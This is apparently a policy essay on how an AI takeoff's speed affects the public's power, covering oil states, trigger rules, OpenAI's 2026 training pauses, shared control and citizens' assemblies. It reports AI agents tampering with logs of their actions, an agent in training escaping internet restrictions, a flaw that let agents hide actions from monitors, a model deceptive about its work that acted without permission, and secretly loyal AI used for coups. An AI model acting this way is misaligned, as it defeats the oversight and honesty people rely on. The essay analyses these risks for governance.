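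The simplest way to remove the public's bargaining power is to replace people with AI that obeys one leader. An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical president whose civil servants and soldiers are perfectly obedient AI agents. This could make government more efficient, and even more democratic, because reluctant civil servants could no longer stall an elected president's policies. But there would also be nobody to refuse an unlawful order or tell the press about it.

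A second way is to build AI with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve an army or a ministry but serves someone else. The head of an AI company could tell its automated researchers to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model would build it into its successor, and so on until the army bought a version. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but the deception is crude and easy to find. Building in a secret loyalty also takes a lot of skilled work, so today a company could hardly do it to a major model without many employees noticing, but this safeguard disappears as AI takes over the research.

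A few executives or officials might keep the best AI for themselves. They could use its superhuman hacking skills to seize control of military robots, or its superhuman political strategy to win elections by landslides and then dismantle the checks on their power one at a time. They could also build weapons in secret, because automated factories would need no workers who might expose the plan.

These dangers would arrive at different times. Obedient or secretly loyal AI can carry out a coup only after governments and armies have deployed it, which usually takes years of testing and procurement. Secret factories also take time to build. A few people could monopolise the best AI much sooner, possibly within days of a model finishing its training, so this danger matters most in a fast takeoff.

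### What happened in oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI economy to a rentier state, as do Drago and Laine. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, so it needs less tax from its citizens. Such states are the best available evidence about governments that don't need taxpayers, but political scientists disagree about what that evidence shows.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. It estimated that being as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lowered a country's score on a ten-point democracy scale by about 1.5 points five years later. The estimate controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the size of its Muslim population and whether it was a rich Western country.

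Poor countries did worse. Ross estimated that a country of twenty million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. Some of that difference comes from how he set up the equation, but it fits his examples of Norway, Britain and the United States, where large oil discoveries did no visible harm to democracy.

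Ross also tested why oil has this effect. He found some support for the taxation explanation, which the writers on AI rely on heavily. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when he controlled for government revenue from ordinary taxes. Government spending accounted for 7% and military spending for 6%. Most of the effect therefore has some other cause, or his measures were too crude to capture it.

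Ten years later, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged the finding. Countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect their politics, such as their history or geography. Haber and Menaldo therefore gathered data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself as its resource wealth changed. They found no general tendency for oil to keep countries authoritarian.

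Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. A handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 countries without it did so more than twice as often as countries with it.

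Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that whatever resource curse exists is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, as have Mexico and Indonesia. Smith and Waldner think that a country's institutions, and the groups its rulers depend on for support, determine how oil affects its politics. Ross's own results partly support their argument, since the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60% when he accounted for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula.

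The comparison with oil states supports a weaker claim than writers on AI make. Oil seems to have helped some authoritarian governments survive, especially once they controlled the oil revenue, but there is little sign that it turns rich, established democracies into dictatorships. Whether AI profits go to governments or stay with companies may matter a great deal, because governments will need taxpayers for longer if companies keep the profits.

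Oil money also doesn't determine how well people live. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onward. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Oman.

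Oman's people gained hospitals and schools but no power over the ruler who provided them. Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers share more of their wealth when they fear more for their own survival. AI that could watch the whole population and break up protests early would leave a ruler with much less to fear, so anyone who counts on the generosity of whoever owns the AI has reason to worry.

In another respect, the comparison understates how much AI could weaken the public's bargaining power. An oil state can do without much of its people's tax money, but it still needs people to pump the oil and defend the government. Oil income let the Shah of Iran rule without allying with any major social class. Strikes spread through the oil fields in the autumn of 1978, and he fled in January 1979. In February the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. AI that replaced the oil workers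 and soldiers would have kept him in power.

### Why speed multiplies a lead

During a takeoff, the public would depend partly on other companies, other governments and regulators with capable AI of their own to restrain the leading developer. How well they could do this depends on how far behind they are, and the same delay leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If research runs ten times as fast as today, a rival four months behind the leader is behind by forty months of today's progress.

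Faster progress would also widen the gap between what a company has and what it releases. In 2026 the public waited about two months for a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, the same wait would cover twenty months of progress at today's pace. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, that is the difference between AI that can do a day's work and AI that can do about nine weeks' work.

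In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo used similar reasoning to argue that one group could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough of a lead to take over the world, even in a takeoff lasting years. He thought that a thirty-year lead in technology was not enough to conquer everyone else for much of history, but probably was during and after the Industrial Revolution. He inferred that the lead needed shrinks as progress speeds up. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough.

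*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a serious mistake in its author's earlier argument, which assumed that a leader could stay a fixed time ahead while everyone sped up. If a company is four months ahead when a new method becomes public and makes all research ten times as fast, its rivals are still as many discoveries behind, but they can now make those discoveries in about twelve days.

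The lag between companies stays at four months only if each company speeds itself up with its own AI and keeps the results private. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Published research that benefits every company is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and shrinks the gap in seconds.

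A short lead can be decisive only if the leader makes much of its progress in private and keeps rivals from stealing or rediscovering it. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. In 2026, Anthropic's progress sped up much more than OpenAI's, which suggests that the speed-up is at least partly private. But employees move between companies, and rivals often find the same ideas within months.

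The leader also has to turn better software into power over other people. Industrial countries used their lead to build ships and guns, but in a fast takeoff software would improve much faster than the factories that make weapons. Kokotajlo pictures a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, which need no new factories, rather than by fighting it. The company's own AI systems might already have taken control of the company by then.

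His claim that the required lead shrinks in proportion to the pace rests on a broad reading of history, and he says he hasn't investigated it in detail. But the calculation of a private company's lead doesn't depend on that claim. Even if no company could conquer anyone, a regulator whose AI was forty months behind would struggle to check what the leading company told it.

### Leverage without time, and time without leverage

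AI would replace some people sooner than others. Software can take over work on a computer as soon as it is good enough, but replacing soldiers or electricians also requires building robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but today's robots can't do most of what people do. The table gives a likely order of events, though surprises in robotics could change it.

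| Who could refuse to cooperate | What replacing them takes | By the end of a one-year takeoff | By the end of a ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI developers | Better AI | Mostly replaceable | Mostly replaceable |
| Office workers and civil servants | Better AI, and employers willing to reorganise | Replaceable in principle, but mostly still in their jobs | Mostly replaceable |
| Soldiers, police and manual workers | Robots, and factories to make them | Mostly still necessary | Replaceable if robots become cheap |
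| Taxpayers | AI profits large enough to fund the state | Still necessary | Much less necessary |

After a one-year takeoff, the owner of a superintelligence would still live in a country that depended on human labour. Workers at ports and power stations could halt the country by striking, and soldiers could refuse orders. In principle, the public would keep nearly all of its bargaining power.

The public might not have time to use its bargaining power. In the Iranian Revolution, about four months passed between the spread of the oil strikes and the fall of the government, and protests had been growing since January 1978. If a one-year takeoff began without warning and the point of no return came halfway through, a movement as fast as the strikes would have to begin within the first two months. A movement that took as long as the whole revolution would finish after the takeoff was over.

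Strikers also need to know what they are striking against. Iranians could see the Shah's government every day, but it would be very hard to persuade an electrician to give up a month's pay to stop a computer program that hadn't yet affected anyone the electrician knew.

If the public still had leverage after the takeoff, people could use it to win a share of the wealth, for example, or limits on how the owner used the AI. The owner would need workers until the robots were ready, which might take years. But the owner's AI would be the best negotiator in the world. It could find the few groups whose cooperation mattered and pay them well, while factories built robots to replace everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even if the United States won a race to superintelligence, liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people in control. If those people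 had lost control of the AI, a strike could put pressure on them without changing what the AI did.

In a takeoff lasting ten years, people would have time to notice and organise, but their leverage would shrink as they did so. If labour's share of American income fell steadily from 60% to 10%, workers would still earn 35% halfway through, and a general strike would do enormous damage. After eight years they would earn 20%, and AI could probably do many of the strikers' jobs.

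Workers might not notice their bargaining power declining until late. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse before AI can do everything. Workers would be better paid than ever shortly before they lost their bargaining power, so it would be hard to persuade them to strike while they still had it.

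The people who lost out first would also have the least power to object. If Drago and Laine are right about the order in which companies automate, these would be young people who don't yet have jobs and so can't strike. Senior staff could still do a company real harm by walking out, but they would have little reason to do so for several years.

AI might weaken protest but leave people able to do damage. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore while lone hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. Sabotage would be a poor substitute for labour's old leverage, because a saboteur can act without the broad support that gives a strike its power. It also gives the government an excuse for more surveillance.

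### Reasons the public might keep some power

People who don't work can have a lot of political influence. Retired people in rich democracies often receive more from the state than they pay in tax, but politicians still compete for their votes. So political power depends less on economic usefulness than the idea of a curse implies. Rights and courts can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still answers to voters.

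Pensioners' votes count even though they no longer work, because officials and soldiers will carry out the result of an election whether or not the losers like it. The public might therefore keep a good deal of power after losing its leverage as workers and taxpayers, as long as enforcement still depended on people who respected the law. Automating the army and police matters more for the survival of democracy than automating offices, because a ruler who replaced those people with AI that obeyed only the ruler could stay in power after losing an election.

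Sharing wealth may also become cheap. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would give everyone their present income, and even a fairly selfish owner might prefer paying that to living among angry neighbours. In Drago and Laine's best case, society resembles a richer and more unequal Norway where everyone lives well. They object that people without capital could no longer affect the wider world, and Oman shows that a ruler can look after people without listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues add that money might buy less than it seems to, because AI companies could outbid people for land and energy.

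Drago and Laine's remedy is to spread AI widely, so that ordinary people own and use it instead of competing with it. Open models, which anyone can download, already spread it to some extent. They would make it much harder for a few people to monopolise a capability, and they let outsiders check a developer's claims.

In a fast takeoff, though, an open model's lag would matter more, as any other rival's would. If progress were ten times as fast, an open model six months behind would be five years behind in today's terms. Running it well also takes computing power, most of which large companies own. Developers would have good reason to keep the most dangerous models closed. Drago and Laine therefore want to protect society against the misuse of AI, which would weaken the case for central control.

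Anyone who tried to seize power would also face powerful rivals. Forethought points out that nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to stage a coup, so executives, generals and party leaders all have reason to support limits on everyone. Several developers with similar AI could inspect one another's systems for secret loyalties. This works only if none of them is far ahead, which is more likely in a slow takeoff where companies share much of their research than in a fast one where they keep it private.

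Rivals who fear each other may also look for allies among the public. A company that wants protection from a government, for instance, has reason to defend courts and elections. But powerful people are generous to allies who have something to offer, and a public that could supply neither labour nor soldiers would have little besides votes and goodwill. The rivals might also find it simpler to make a deal that leaves the public out.

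AI could take over the role of the South Korean commanders. Developers can train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help stage a coup or build secret loyalties into AI systems. An AI has no career to lose or family to threaten, so it might refuse more reliably than an officer would. If every AI soldier and official behaved like this, automation could make coups harder than they are now.

Much would depend on who trained the AI and how they told it to handle difficult cases. Forethought imagines military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no instructions about which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, when officials disagree about what the law requires, those robots might go along with a coup. Human soldiers also misjudge such situations, but they don't all make the same mistake, whereas thousands of copies of one AI probably would.

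Even AI that never made such a mistake would protect people only from illegal orders. In most of the world, a company can legally build a superintelligence or replace its whole workforce, and AI trained to follow the law would help it do both.

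## Rules and claims settled before a takeoff

A company can legally build a superintelligence because no legislature has yet forbidden it. What the law allows during a takeoff will depend mostly on what legislatures did beforehand. Treaties, ownership of AI companies' profits, and the instructions developers give their models will also depend mostly on earlier decisions. People who could not keep up with a takeoff might still influence it by settling these matters early.

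A trigger rule takes effect when a specified measurement or event occurs. Lawmakers adopt it in advance, so most of the response happens before the takeoff, and mainly detection and enforcement remain. A fast takeoff then gives the public an earlier deadline for shaping the response, and ends the public's influence only if that deadline has already passed.

Acting early also means that a rule's opponents, rather than its supporters, have to win a vote. Because legislation is easy to block, the developer has the advantage while no rule exists, but a rule already in force is hard to remove. Even the EU's amendment of the AI Act, which took eight months, would have been far too slow to remove a rule during a three-month takeoff.

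### What people can't leave to later AI

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered how to prepare for a takeoff of unknown speed. They expected a takeoff lasting years or decades to go better, partly because concern would spread through society and perhaps hundreds of times as much work would go into safety. They therefore recommended pushing for a slow takeoff wherever possible. But they thought safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, since fewer people would have time to help if takeoff were fast.

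The public could follow the same advice by writing rules that would work in a three-month takeoff while supporting measures to lengthen the takeoff. In a slow takeoff, later voters could fill any gaps in the rules.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that some hard questions, such as most of those about nanotechnology, can be left to superintelligent AI as long as it does what people want. But preventing a small group from seizing power can't wait, because the group could do so with less advanced AI, and any later superintelligence would then work for that group. Other tasks, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing officials, need an early start because they can take years however good the available advice is.

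Bargains between rivals also get harder to make once one of them has won. A country with a one-in-five chance of winning the race to superintelligence would do well to swap it for a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources. Its expected share is the same, and it no longer risks ending up with nothing. After the race, the winner has no such reason to share. Companies are in a similar position today, and a company that isn't sure of winning has more reason to accept a heavy tax on the winner.

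MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that starting an intelligence explosion sooner could make it slower, because developers would use up some of the possible software improvements before AI could exploit them all at once. But public institutions could still end up with less time to act. If the point of no return comes halfway through the takeoff, starting six months sooner removes six months of warning, and the takeoff would have to last a year longer to make up for it.

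### A trigger rule from measurement to enforcement

A legislature, a developer or several governments together can adopt a trigger rule. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much AI capabilities may grow within a given period. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists trigger rules that developers have already adopted, which commit them to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

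Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "Critical" level of risk needs safeguards during development, even if the company never intends to release it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes AI self-improvement among the risks it covers. One sign of the Critical level in that version was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A three-month takeoff could be over before those months had passed. The other sign, a superhuman AI research scientist, could appear sooner but is harder to measure.

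MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a trigger beforehand because people may not react to a series of modest advances. Their example is when AI has automated half of the labour of machine learning researchers. A lot would depend on how lawmakers defined that half. AI already writes most of Anthropic's approved code, so a rule based on code would have taken effect by now. In August, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If that share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass half around January 2027.

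A rule based on the pace of progress would more directly address what the public has to worry about. Suppose a law caps each developer's software progress at three times the late-2026 pace. Every two weeks, the developer trains a small reference model with its latest methods and records how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed score. At the late-2026 pace, that amount halves every 4.5 months, or falls by about 7% every two weeks. At three times that pace, it would fall by about 19% every two weeks. The developer must pause only after two consecutive falls larger than that, so a single lucky discovery wouldn't trigger a pause.

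If a takeoff began just after a reading and immediately exceeded the cap, the rule might work like this:

| Step | Who acts | Day of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Record two readings above the cap | The developer, with an auditor on site | 28 |
| Repeat the latest measurement | The auditor | 31 |
| Order a pause | A regulator, who must issue the order unless the auditor finds an error | 32 |
| Stop automated research jobs | The developer and its data centre operators | 33 |
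| Confirm that the jobs have stopped | Inspectors with access to computing logs | 35 |

The halfway point of a three-month takeoff is around day 45, so the pause would come with ten days to spare. With monthly readings, the second reading would come around day 60, which is too late. The pause would also come too late if research accelerated gradually and stayed under the cap for the first few weeks.

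The order would let customers' services and safety research continue. It might last 60 days, and the developer could then resume if the regulator and a separate review board both approved. A legislature could pass a longer-lasting law during the pause if it moved as fast as Congress did on the PATRIOT Act, but not if it took as long as the response to COVID-19.

A developer could cheat by keeping its best methods out of the reference model. The AI doing the research might also tamper with the readings, as OpenAI's agents tried to do with records of their actions during the Hugging Face attack. An auditor would therefore need to see the methods used in the company's main training runs, and would need computers that the company's AI could not reach.

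### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI showed that the last steps of such a rule are technically feasible when it twice paused some of its own training in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be at the Critical level for hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued.

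The next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

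OpenAI can now stop individual jobs much faster. In August it told staff to pause any activity that its monitoring had flagged at the highest level if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. By November, a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Enforcement can be quick if the company cooperates.

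It is unclear how much outside pressure contributed to OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI gave two reasons for it, the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. The pause resulted partly from a trigger rule, since the Critical level had been company policy for more than a year. But by then OpenAI faced a bill in Congress and a lawsuit from Florida. There was also pressure from inside. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, describing "a lot of real concern" among researchers at the AI companies.

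Florida's request for a court order came too late to have caused the September pause. Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in alignment tests. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, chief executive Sam Altman described the cancellation as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. Commercial reasons could explain that decision without any public influence.

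OpenAI alone decided when to resume work. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said in August that work would stay stopped until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. But OpenAI wrote those requirements, and under its framework an internal group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees them.

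The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

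Developers would find a pause much harder to accept during a takeoff. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a developer that paused for 11 days would lose nearly four months of progress at today's pace. Rivals might also keep going. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said during the August pause that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop for a week or two after an embarrassing failure, but they give little reason to expect one to stop when it is about to win.

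### Shared control of the strongest systems

A pause does not change who directs the systems a company already has. Shared control would prevent any one person from directing them alone. For example, a rule might require two people who cannot dismiss each other to act together to change the strongest model's instructions or assign it a new task. Legislatures, company boards or governments negotiating a treaty could adopt such a rule. It could apply all the time, or only once models reach a stated level of capability.

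MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread control more widely by distributing data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many groups. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools that help branches of government check one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi, but sharing control among companies would not give the public any.

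Formal control can fail when nobody will act on it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it could not keep him out. The people who share control can also make a deal at everyone else's expense. The public is safer if some of those people answer to voters or courts and can refuse such a deal without losing their jobs.

### Published instructions to AI models

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The January 2026 version of the constitution says that Anthropic's model, Claude, should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October around five values. The foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

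*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. A government could require this of any AI it buys. Chan and colleagues also suggest telling the public what instructions government systems follow.

Published principles for an AI's behavior would apply whenever it acted, so they could guide it during a takeoff that moved too fast for a regulator. They give the public some influence because people can object to what is published, and an official who later wanted an AI to do something forbidden would first have to change the principles. Citizens could also help write them.

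It is hard to decide in advance what an AI should do when its instructions conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how sure it would have to be that a president's order was unconstitutional before refusing. They would also like AI to refuse some legal requests if these would help someone gain extreme power. That would cover a gap in the law but give whoever wrote the instructions a great deal of influence over legitimate politics.

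Models don't always follow their instructions either. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without the user's permission. OpenAI found the problem in testing and withheld the model. During a takeoff, companies would have less time for such tests, and a company could secretly train its internal model to follow different instructions from the published ones.

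### Claims to future wealth

Legislatures can also settle in advance who will profit from superintelligence. A company will more easily agree to share its gains before it knows how large they will be. Legislatures could buy shares in developers for a public fund, or pass a tax that rises automatically with AI companies' profits and use the revenue to pay every citizen a dividend. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that Bores proposed a dividend during his congressional campaign and challenged AI companies to support it, since their chief executives had suggested similar ideas.

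Alaska's experience shows that a claim written into a constitution lasts better than one set by ordinary law. Since 1976 the state constitution has required Alaska to put part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund, and politicians cannot spend the principal. The fund has survived because the constitution is hard to change. An ordinary law sets the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016, after oil prices fell and the state badly wanted the money for the first time, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and each resident received $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on the normal budget process.

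Shares in citizens' own names would probably be harder to take away than a yearly payment. But they would be worth little if the company moved its most valuable work into a new firm, and nobody could enforce them against an owner who no longer obeyed courts. Claims to wealth therefore depend on the other measures to ensure that owners still obey the courts.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for settling these questions early is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026. It is a scenario like *AI 2027*, but it describes what the group thinks should happen rather than what it predicts will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

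The public has little control at the start of the scenario. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes hardly anything, according to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. Alarming new models and fear for jobs make voters want something done, and both candidates propose increasingly dramatic measures. In 2028 or 2029 the president has to choose among five options, one of which is Plan A.

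Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the deal that follows. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario, so the account is sympathetic. The United States and China each fear that slowing down would let the other race ahead, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of new chips and trace the existing ones, then move them to data centres both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion.

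AI companies keep working under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They keep these AI systems in closely guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments still make ordinary policy.

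Voters also pass a citizens' dividend that rises with the production of computing power. It grows from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, doubling every four months. Those sums depend on extraordinary economic growth, so they are a poor guide to what an actual dividend would pay. The scenario also assumes trustworthy AI forecasters help voters and politicians make wise choices.

The deal relies on what the group calls total research transparency. A researcher at METR explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Customers' data would stay private, and nobody could directly access the trained models.

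The METR researcher had just investigated several AI companies and found the existing arrangements frustrating. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish, and companies could redact their answers. For months only a few METR employees could discuss all the evidence. With total transparency, outsiders could notice problems they had not thought to ask about, and a company's competitors could point out when it broke a rule. It would also be much harder to build secret loyalties into AI.

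Publishing all research would also shrink the leading developer's advantage. But companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, the United States would give up much of its advantage over China, and any hidden project would benefit from the published work. The METR researcher expects the world to settle for a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors.

Timing may be the plan's biggest weakness. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If a one-year takeoff began in May 2028, the president elected that November would take office with four months of the takeoff left. Plan A could then work only if the current president agreed to at least a crude version of the deal and engineers started on the monitoring technology well before the election.

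### Who would decide under Plan A

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, the scenario bans whatever most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

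If bargaining fails, each country can destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own in doing so. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show whether missiles are on their way. No instrument can show as clearly that AI research has become dangerous, and experts would probably disagree about whether it had. Without a better way to resolve disputes, governments might hesitate to sign an agreement that put their economies at such risk.

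In a reply below the essay, one of the scenario's writers said the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The writer argued that even without one, transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation. That may be true for the two governments, but the public would be in a weak position. Although citizens would know far more about AI research than they do now, they would have no formal part in deciding what to ban after the American election. People in smaller countries would have even less influence.

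The monitoring could also hurt the public, because governments would be able to inspect most AI use when people relied on AI for everything from business to political campaigns. By the essay's calculation, the plan allows a hundred thousand advanced chips' worth of computing for fully private use, compared with a hundred billion for use without that protection. The scenario's writer replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. But a government that wanted to watch its opponents would have a strong reason to drop the allowance for private use.

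### Favouritism, mistakes and repeal

Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to pause AI research could slow every company except a favoured one. An automatic rule based on published measurements would leave less room for favouritism than a minister's discretion, and courts could review each order within days. Politicians may still prefer discretion. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wondered why a candidate in 2028 wouldn't simply promise to take over the AI companies, since many voters dislike them and existing emergency laws might allow it.

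Early rules can also make a mistake hard to undo. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every 4.5 months, in three years a developer could match such a model with 1/256 of the computing power and fall outside the law. SB 53 provides for yearly advice on updating its definitions, but legislators would have to act on it. They could instead let a regulator change the measurements that determine which models are covered, under public rules, and still decide for themselves what happens once a model is covered.

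The hardest problem is that people may abandon a commitment when keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models (models given extra training), a change that a former employee criticized in Fortune (2025). OpenAI also said at the time that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The public would most need those requirements during such competition.

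Law can make such commitments firmer. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though developers can revise those frameworks. A trigger rule in a statute would be harder to change, and one in a constitutional amendment or treaty harder still. If repealing the rule takes longer than the takeoff, it only has to remain in force until the takeoff begins.

Making a rule slow to repeal doesn't help if the officials in charge refuse to enforce it. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general, independent auditors or citizens ask a court to order the pause. They could also require data centre operators to stop the jobs once the auditor confirms the readings. Operators would need legal protection from the developer if they complied, and would have to expect a penalty for refusing that was larger than the profit from carrying on.

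## Faster ways for the public to decide

Rules adopted before a takeoff will not settle every choice that comes up during one. If a regulator pauses a developer for 60 days, for example, someone has to decide whether the developer may start again. The public can influence that decision only if people can work out what they want within those 60 days. A poll takes a few days, but many respondents will have barely thought about the question. Getting a considered answer from ordinary people has usually taken months or years.

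### Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence on an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a judge as its chair. The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017 and recommended a much more liberal law. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. Legal abortion services began in January 2019, about 25 months after the assembly's first weekend on abortion.

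The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but he rejected three proposals at once, and his government weakened or dropped many others. The members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. The main climate law followed that August.

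The results differed partly because Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so voters made the final decision, while the French members depended on a president's promise. But Irish voters don't always agree with their assemblies. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on a later assembly's recommendations but reworded by the government.

Both processes would be too slow for a one-year takeoff that came without warning. Ireland's five months of discussion would end just before the halfway point, leaving almost no time to act on the result by then, and France's eight months would run past that point.

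Governments short of time can hold a smaller consultation instead. In 2023, while preparing for an international summit that November, Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) tested five scenarios for the future of AI on members of the public. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) says the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been. The experts GO-Science consulted agreed that the country would need large-scale public deliberation on AI safety rules.

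### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026 Landemore proposed a way to consult much of the world without waiting for assemblies. Google, Meta and OpenAI could ask hundreds of millions of people the same questions in one week, since Gemini has more than 900 million monthly users and Meta's AI has about a billion. The companies would ask what people want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The answers would go into a "global constitution" for AI, which people would then improve in slower stages.

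| Tier | How people take part | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation through AI platforms | Each person answers a chatbot's questions, and AI models combine the answers into a draft | Months |
| Online deliberation | People discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators | Longer than the first tier, though Landemore gives no figure |
| Assemblies and referendums | Local and national assemblies send their results to a global assembly, with referendums where possible | Several years |

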